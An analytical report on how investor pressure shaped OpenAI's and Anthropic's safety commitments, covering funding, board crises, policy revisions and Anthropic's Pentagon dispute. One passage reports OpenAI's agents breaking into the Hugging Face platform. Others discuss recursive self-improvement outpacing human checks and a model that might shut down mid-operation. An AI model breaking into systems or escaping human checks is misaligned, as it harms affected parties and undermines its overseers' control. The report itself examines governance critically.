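| Source of money | Sum discussed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More donations | Tens of millions of dollars (Altman's estimate) or hundreds of millions (Brockman's and Sutskever's) | Just under $50 million arrived in 2018, against a goal of $100 million |
| A for-profit company led by Musk | $200 million to $1 billion at first | Brockman and Sutskever would not give him control |
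| A merger with Musk's car company, Tesla | A budget of $1 billion, growing quickly | OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla |
| A sale of digital tokens, used to buy compute in advance | Not recorded | Safety staff had concerns, and Musk expected it to ruin OpenAI's credibility |
| Shares with a capped return | Four or five large companies were interested | OpenAI adopted this plan in 2019 |

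Altman reported that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was irked by the plan for a company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. Even that sum would have been less than a quarter of what DeepMind spent in 2017.

In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, agreed. He warned that publishing research openly without being able to compete might make matters worse, because Google could copy every advance for free. He also saw a risk in forming a new company, because its investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He recommended that OpenAI join Tesla, his employer, so he had an interest in the outcome.

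Brockman answered Musk the same evening. He had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments among the people he approached. Even so, he wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit and to put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, adding that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He also proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 employees to 900 in four years, but did not explain how a nonprofit would pay for all this.

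Musk left the board in February. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman later testified that OpenAI had been operating on a small budget with very little cash in reserve, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026).

### The turn to investors

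OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. A draft Altman sent to Musk said OpenAI had not been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit and had feared that becoming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission. It promised that the mission would come before investors' returns, and that OpenAI would merge with a like-minded organisation, even for no payout, if that would avoid a dangerous race.

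The draft also said OpenAI would focus on research, with no commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make money only after building safe AGI. The draft allowed licensing if it did not distract the researchers. At this point the plan closely resembled the one Sutskever later adopted at Safe Superintelligence.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI moved its computing to Microsoft's cloud. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with OpenAI's origin as a stand against giant corporations controlling powerful technology. OpenAI began selling access to its language models in June 2020, 15 months after the draft, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft invested another $2 billion through 2022 and announced $10 billion more in January 2023.

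No published document shows Microsoft ordering OpenAI to sell products. Microsoft hardly needed to, because each larger model cost more to train and investors would pay for the next one only if they expected revenue. OpenAI abandoned its plan to postpone commercial activity without any recorded dispute over the mission. That is consistent with mission drift, but also with an honest decision that the first plan could not work.

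The nonprofit's directors still had great power on paper. In a message he drafted for Musk in October 2022, Altman wrote that OpenAI's structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. Yet Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and about his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. If so, the board did not get the information it needed to supervise the company's most important product.

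### Five days in November 2023

Four of the six directors, including Sutskever and Toner, voted to dismiss Altman. Events then moved very fast:

- **Friday 17 November.** The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft had little notice. Brockman resigned, as did three senior researchers.
- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors, including Thrive Capital and Microsoft, pushed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign but missed the deadline for a deal.
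- **Sunday 19 November.** Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated talks at OpenAI's headquarters. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. It also approached Anthropic about a merger, which Dario Amodei declined to discuss.
- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised for his part in the dismissal.
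- **Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** The two sides agreed on Altman's return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Altman stayed off the board for the time being and accepted an investigation.

Investors wanted this result. They had no votes, but they could withhold money, and Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. However, the board had resisted a weekend of their pressure when it appointed Shear, and its position collapsed after the staff's letter. Investors' most effective contribution was Microsoft's job offer, which gave hundreds of employees somewhere to go together, with enough computing power to continue their work.

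Many employees also had a strong financial motive to sign, because the dismissal put Thrive's purchase of their shares at risk. But the number of signatures does not prove that money was the main motive. Some employees were loyal to Altman or thought that OpenAI would fall apart without him. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. Once most of their colleagues had signed, the others risked being left behind at an empty company.

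The board explained its decision badly, which made both groups' task easier. An internal memo said that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance", which left employees to guess what Altman had done. Yet The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and other documents for the directors, alleging that Altman had misled executives and the board, particularly about safety. Toner did not explain her reasons publicly until May 2024. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, Altman testified that the morning after directors dismissed him, they asked him to come back. His account suggests that they lost confidence in their decision almost at once.

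The board's poor explanation of its decision probably best explains why the staff united against it so quickly. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible, and the value of their shares made the matter urgent. A board that had prepared a successor, briefed senior researchers and published its evidence might have kept enough people to survive. So the crisis does not prove that investors would defeat any board that put safety first. But even a well-prepared board would have had to persuade much of the staff to stay and accept a lower price for their shares.

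The evidence about Altman's conduct remains incomplete. A law firm concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", but it published no written report. Altman rejoined the board. Safety was only one of the directors' concerns, so the episode is better evidence about a board's power over a chief executive than about whether OpenAI would have delayed a dangerous model.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

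In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find a way within four years to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the work.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of compute while OpenAI kept buying more. If OpenAI's supply tripled, 20% of the old total would be less than 7% of the new one. OpenAI did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years, so outsiders could not check whether it was on schedule.

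Even so, OpenAI apparently broke the promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

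This is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the board crisis. Management made the decision, it involved no accusations about anyone's character, and assigning the chips to safety research would have slowed OpenAI's growth somewhat without threatening its survival. Investors had no vote, but they may have influenced the decision indirectly, because chips were scarce and any chip assigned to safety research could not serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model. OpenAI could also argue that research on present models, which continued elsewhere in the company, was a better use of the chips. But it had chosen the 20% figure itself, after ChatGPT's success had shown how much customers wanted its products.

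Many of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 said that the company was giving safety a lower priority. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, estimated that the number of people working on the dangers of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. Some may have left for other reasons, such as better offers, and those who stayed may have disagreed with the criticism. But the departures removed some of the employees most likely to object to a risky release.

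Employees' shares, which had helped unite the staff against the board, also gave OpenAI a way to discourage criticism from people who left. Its exit agreements allowed it to cancel the equity of former employees who refused to promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it in May 2024, and Altman said he had not known about the provision.

### A bargain over control

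OpenAI said in December 2024 that it had to free its business from the nonprofit's control to attract more investment, and ten months of bargaining followed. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from former employees and other critics, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI subpoenaed six nonprofits that opposed its plan, and they called the subpoenas an attempt to silence them. In February 2025 Musk offered about $97.4 billion for the company. OpenAI called this a "sham bid" in a counterclaim, Courthouse News reported. Whether or not the bid was sincere, it gave the attorneys general a figure to compare with whatever the nonprofit would receive.

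Every party with something to withhold got part of what it wanted.

| Party | What it could withhold | What it got in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and other new investors | Future funding | Ordinary shares with no cap on profit |
| Microsoft | Its rights under earlier contracts | A stake worth about $135 billion and a promise to buy $250 billion of its cloud services |
| The two attorneys general | Legal consent | Continued nonprofit control, with conditions on safety |
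| The nonprofit | Its control of the company | A stake worth about $130 billion, with control retained |

OpenAI's managers got a company that could raise money more easily. It could also buy computing power from more suppliers, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. People who feared an AI catastrophe had no part in the negotiations and depended on the attorneys general to represent them.

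In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the deal, Taylor argued that the more the company succeeds, the more its nonprofit can give away. So far the gifts have had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Foundation announced $1 billion of spending in March 2026, less than 1% of the value of its stake, and Fortune (2026) reported that the money would go to health research and to easing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. These causes are worthwhile, but funding them would not make up for the harm if the company became careless about its models.

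### Musk's lawsuit and what the jury decided

Musk sued in August 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors found that the time limit barred the claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment, then followed the verdict form's instructions to skip the remaining questions. They therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had assisted, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct should count against him.

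Claims of breach of trust had to be filed within three years, so the dispute was about what had happened before August 2021. OpenAI argued that Musk had stopped donating in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

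The jury decided the case on a deadline and never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so the verdict supports neither side's claims about them. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, believed he would have won if the jury had reached the main claim, and plans to appeal. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports both statements.

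The documents and testimony were informative, though each side chose what to present. Musk had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, with himself in charge, so it is hard to believe that the idea itself shocked him as a donor. Brockman, another founder, had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start such a company and cut Musk out of it. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would never have a for-profit subsidiary.

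Musk's case also shows that making a gift gives a donor little protection. He was the largest early donor and the world's richest person, but he could not get a court to rule on what OpenAI had done with the money. The attorneys general had more effect without going to trial.

### Three dismissals and a delayed share offering

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

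The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR had recently investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

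Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the messages, and both could be partly true. A company may have good reasons to stop employees from sharing secrets, even with a trusted evaluator, but it may also enforce that rule selectively against people who embarrass it. Whatever OpenAI intended, the remaining researchers must now guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator, and some will probably say less.

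OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to sell shares to the public. It confirmed in June 2026 that it had filed for an offering but said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, and Altman said in September that the offering would not happen until 2027. Until then, OpenAI can disclose less than a public company must, and it has no daily share price. OpenAI has not said that safety was the reason for the delay, and it loses little by waiting because it can raise money privately at a valuation of $852 billion.

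### Capture by investors or the price of influence

Critics can argue that investors captured OpenAI. It promised research free from financial obligations, then took money from Microsoft, sold products, reinstated the chief executive its board had dismissed, left a safety team short of chips and removed the limit on investors' profits. Defenders can reply that without investors, OpenAI would have become a small laboratory that others could ignore.

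Many of the main facts fit both accounts. Donations fell far short of the pledge, and the cost of frontier models rose beyond anything donors had offered. Altman's return protected investors' money, but it also kept nearly all the staff, without whom OpenAI would have had little influence. Selling products could be either a surrender to investors or the only way to pay for the next model.

Outside money increased the rewards for ambitions that OpenAI's leaders already had. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever were already thinking about the value of their shares, and Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. The founders went looking for investors, so the word "capture" is also misleading if it implies that outsiders took something the founders were trying to keep.

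Two episodes are hard to reconcile with the defence that OpenAI gave up only as much of its mission as it had to. First, it neither found the chips for Superalignment nor explained publicly why it could not. Second, although OpenAI may have had to drop the profit cap, its claim in 2024 that investors required an end to nonprofit control turned out to be wrong. The nonprofit stayed in control, and five months after the restructuring OpenAI closed a funding round at $852 billion, nearly three times its valuation in April 2025.

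The mission's survival alone does not make the compromise worthwhile. OpenAI's money raised its chance of building powerful AI first, but ChatGPT also put Google on what Hassabis called a wartime footing, and departing employees founded several more competitors. OpenAI probably added more to d, the danger from a faster race in the risk inequality, than any other safety-minded organisation. The best counterargument is that OpenAI can still use its influence to slow the race. Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to AI's capabilities, and rivals have more reason to respond to such a proposal from OpenAI than from a nonprofit with $50 million a year.

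## Anthropic from private rounds to the stock market, 2021 to 2026

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with a group of senior colleagues, including his sister Daniela. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that Microsoft's investment was not why they left. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

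Several members of the group had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The group agreed with OpenAI that models would keep improving as developers spent more on computing power, so the company they founded in January 2021 needed the same kind of funding as the one they had left.

Accounts conflict on whether the founders told early backers that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen says he discussed this with Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in the first round, and that Moskovitz understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Nobody has published a written version of that promise. In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic said only that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

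Anthropic told investors something different. In a pitch that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, it planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic could have kept both promises by training a frontier model and not releasing it, but then it would have had little to sell.

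### From $124 million to $119.5 billion

The table lists the main sources of Anthropic's capital. It leaves out some smaller rounds, and commitments that investors had not yet paid.

| Date | Main investors | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and others | $124 million | Not announced |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and others | $580 million | Not announced |
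| From late 2022 | Google | About $300 million at first, then up to $2 billion | Various |
| 2023 to 2025 | Amazon | $8 billion | Various |
| March 2025 | Venture investors | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | Venture investors, Qatar's state fund and others | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Singapore's state fund, Abu Dhabi's MGX and others | $30 billion | $380 billion |
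| May 2026 | Private investors | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | The public and seven technology companies | $119.5 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Much of the first $704 million came from people who said they worried about AI. Tallinn had funded research on catastrophic risk for years, and Bankman-Fried, who supplied about $500 million, presented himself as a philanthropist with similar concerns. His company, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Investors who share a company's concerns are therefore not always reliable, and the company cannot fully control who owns their shares next.

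Cloud companies then became the main backers. Amazon invested its $8.0 billion through convertible notes (loans that turn into shares), according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of filings from Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's cloud and chips, so some of the money went back to Amazon as revenue.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was the largest in history. The public part initially raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which took the public part to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately: Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the memory maker Micron, and an affiliate of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

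*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that about $12.5 billion of the $26 billion in purchases counted towards financing the buyers had already agreed to provide, with about $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD. Anthropic gained by getting this money at once, without having to meet the conditions attached to it. AMD, for instance, had tied its money to the delivery and installation of its own chips. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

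### Where Anthropic gave something up

Costly tests of a safety mission are easier to find at Anthropic than at Google. In his November essay, Amodei writes that at many points Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders can check only some of these cases.

**The first chatbot.** Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic says it chose to use Claude for safety research first, and began to release it in 2023, when it was no longer so far ahead of publicly available AI. It had made no public promise to wait. The delay gave OpenAI the first mass market for chatbots, which turned out to be worth many billions of dollars. But nobody knew that in 2022, and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview. Anthropic also had few customers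 to lose and no large commercial investor pressing it for revenue, so the episode is better evidence of the founders' original intentions than of whether those intentions survive outside money.

**Filters against biological weapons.** Since 2025 Anthropic has run extra software on its strongest models to block requests for help with biological weapons. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that for some models this came to nearly 5% of the cost of answering users, a figure only Anthropic can confirm. The expense recurs with every request, so it increases as the company grows. The filters also protect Anthropic from the lawsuits and bans that would follow an attack.

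**Limits on military use.** The best-documented test is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

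In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on weapons that fight without human control. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met him on 24 February 2026, called his concerns "understandable" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits.

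Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, including non-military business. This was potentially much worse than losing the contract, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. If the courts had left the ban in force, it could have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

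Anthropic told the court that investors and more than a hundred business customers had raised concerns. It kept both limits, although Reuters reported in March that some investors were urging it to calm the dispute. 1789 Capital, a venture firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., had already abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Courts have so far reached opposite conclusions. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the challenges.

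- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in March and struck most of them down on 27 August, including the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Among her reasons was that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.
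- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

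It is hard to separate what the designation has cost Anthropic from what the company predicted it would cost. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but her injunction suspended many of them within a month. The company later said the designation had cost it billions in lost business, Reuters reports. Anthropic had a legal interest in giving a high figure, and no outsider has checked it. Even so, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). The refusal also won the company admirers, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

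Anthropic's motives are best judged by what it knew when it decided. Hegseth had spelled out the punishment two days before Amodei refused, so the company knowingly risked much more than it turned out to lose. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI has a comparable episode on the public record. However, the two limits had little to do with the risk of AI escaping human control. They were also contract terms, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop a breach. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will defend a principle against its largest government customer, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a profitable model because it might be dangerous, which is the decision its mission most depends on.

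Anthropic came closest to that decision in April 2026, when it finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and close security flaws. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. So the danger Anthropic cited was at least partly real.

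No one has published an estimate of the revenue Anthropic gave up. The restriction began when sales were growing very fast. The general public waited about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially by advertising the model's power and introducing the company to security teams at large companies. By August the government was discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos while still defending the ban in court. Anthropic probably did lose sales for the sake of safety, but it could easily afford to at the time, and a two-month restriction is a modest test for a company that may one day have to wait for years.

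### Where Anthropic loosened a commitment

**Releasing at the frontier.** In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common tests. People who had heard about Moskovitz's conversation accused the company of breaking its word. It may not have, since a private understanding is easy to misremember and "meaningfully" is vague. But Anthropic was no longer behaving as it did in 2022, when it held Claude back because the model was more advanced than what the public could use. The change brought in customers and somewhat reduced trust in the company among people worried about catastrophe.

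Anthropic has since gone much further. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe consider this the most dangerous step, because models could then improve faster than people can check them. Anthropic may believe that a careful company should take the step first, and Amodei has proposed legal limits on how fast such self-improvement can go. Still, early backers who expected Anthropic to avoid advancing the frontier could not have expected this.

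**Money from the Gulf.** Amodei has long argued that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do. In early 2024, while FTX's bankruptcy managers were selling its shares in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for national security reasons. A fund from the United Arab Emirates bought some of the shares, so even then the exclusion did not cover the whole Gulf. Anthropic received none of the money from that sale.

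In July 2025 Wired published a message that Amodei had sent to his staff. He told them Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, and said he was not thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted the money because he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He wanted investors who would get a financial return and no influence, but acknowledged that the prospect of further money could give them some anyway.

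Qatar's state fund joined the round two months later, and Abu Dhabi's MGX helped lead the February 2026 round. The harm so far has been to Anthropic's reputation, since there is no published evidence that either fund has affected a decision about a model. Amodei's message is valuable because he wrote it for colleagues, not the public. It shows that he knew which principle he was giving up and justified doing so with the standard argument for compromise. That argument could justify taking money from almost any source, and Amodei did not say what limit he would set.

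Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic said this would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of the policy, points out that the pause was only "implicit" in this system and that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Staff apparently took the policy more seriously than that. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast".

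| Date | What Anthropic's policy required | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | About $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Still a pause, but with vaguer thresholds in place of some numerical ones | About $18 billion |
| May 2025 | Weaker security against theft by employees who already have access to the systems that handle models | $61.5 billion |
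| February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic is leading the race and also thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | $380 billion |

Within a week of the October 2024 revision, SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

The revision of February 2026 changed the most. Whether Anthropic had to stop used to depend on its own safeguards. It now also depends on what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic's leaders judge whether both conditions hold. If Anthropic is second in the race, or thinks it is, it can carry on with a model whose dangers it has not learned to control. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made no sense to bind the company unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review of some of them, and listed the stronger safeguards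 it would like the whole industry to adopt.

Kaplan's reasoning fits Gan's finding that a laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. But Anthropic could have predicted this in 2023, when it was already racing against OpenAI and Google. The old promise was valuable mainly because it committed Anthropic to stop even if that meant losing ground. Its replacement commits Anthropic to caution when it has a lead and so loses least by being careful, much as the strongest team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues takes only as much care as its lead allows.

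*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that every step came at a higher valuation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's valuation rose with almost every round, so any change would have coincided with a higher one. The timing of the last revision is more interesting because Anthropic published it on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. The company gave up the strictest limit on how it could build its models in the same week that it risked billions of dollars to keep two limits on how a customer could use them.

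A hard-headed investor might have preferred that Anthropic drop the two military limits and keep the promise to pause. Dropping the limits would have kept a customer without any technical drawback, and the promise had never stopped a training run, so it was not yet holding the company back. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders no longer believed in the promise but did believe in the limits. If so, their convictions influence the company more than its investors or its written policies do, and those convictions have moved towards continuing to build.

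### The pressure in February and the pledge in November

Amodei's remark about the "incredible" pressure to survive economically while keeping Anthropic's values also dates from February. Quiroz-Gutierrez pairs it with Amodei's earlier warning that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". On 19 November, the first day of trading, Amodei told the public that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure", he added, according to NPR.

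The two statements are compatible, since a company can feel pressure without giving in to it. The November pledge is harder to reconcile with the written policy of February, which included a condition about leading the race that Amodei's pledge did not. Mowshowitz also concludes from the share filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not pace frontier development unless the rest of the industry does. The filing's more cautious wording is probably the better guide to what Anthropic feels bound to do, because investors can sue over a misleading filing but nobody can enforce a speech at the Nasdaq.

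Amodei responded to the worry about the stock market by saying that the offering put the company in a "stronger financial position" and so strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. The figures support his claim about the company's finances. Together with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted earlier, the $117 billion from the offering would give Anthropic close to $250 billion. Zinner puts the commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September at $70.7 billion. Anthropic could pay more than three times that amount without selling anything, so it could survive a delay of several months or even a year. Its cash would now also cover more than half of its commitments through 2030.

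The record also gives the second half some support. Anthropic refused Hegseth two weeks after it announced a $30 billion funding round, and the contract at stake was worth less than 1% of that sum. A poorer company might have signed. But Anthropic was also richer than ever when it gave up its promise to pause, so money does not reliably make it more cautious. The money also will not last if Anthropic spends it as planned, since its stated uses include more computing power.

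The offering also does nothing to reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company with $250 billion in cash can hold back a model for six months without fearing bankruptcy, but it may lose customers to OpenAI and struggle to win them back. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, and how Anthropic's executives would then have to defend themselves to angry investors every quarter. Amodei's warning about the sidelines was about this kind of pressure.

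Critics worry at least as much about Anthropic's own staff. Its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each, though the distribution is surely very uneven. NPR reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. An employee with the average holding could therefore have made more than $4 million before tax and still had about $40 million that depended on the share price. Having that much cash makes it easier to resign over a reckless release, though the remaining shares make it more tempting to approve one. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects sudden wealth to inflate egos and make people feel that more is at stake.

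Changes in the share price frequently remind employees that they have money at stake. The price rose 17% on the first day of trading, to $97.17, then fell more than 8% on the second, to $88.91. After many such swings, employees may learn to ignore them, but they may also come to see each product launch as something that affects their own savings.

Suppliers who own shares are a subtler problem. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and Amazon's stake alone was worth about $219 billion at the offering price. A long pause would hurt both companies as owners and as sellers of computing power, though Google's own models might win customers from Claude. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic receives financing and what happens if it misses its rent, but that this does not show anyone has used those rights as pressure. No public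 evidence shows that a supplier has asked Anthropic to release a model sooner.

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) makes the same criticism as Mowshowitz, that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. The prospectus does warn that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that Anthropic's safeguards may prove inadequate. Shareholders would struggle to claim later that they weren't warned, which gives the directors some protection if they ever decide to wait.

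The founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, to limit their own conflict of interest. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Each founder would still keep about $4 billion, which is enough to influence anyone's judgment, although having more would make little difference to what they could buy.

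Large gifts also tempt a company to justify commercial decisions by the money they raise for charity. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), corporate law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argued that OpenAI can present a controversial contract as income for its charitable parent. They thought Anthropic had no such excuse, because it had no charity to fund and existed mainly to build AI safely. That was true in April, but since November anyone at Anthropic who wants to release a model early can point out that a higher share price would mean more money for good causes.

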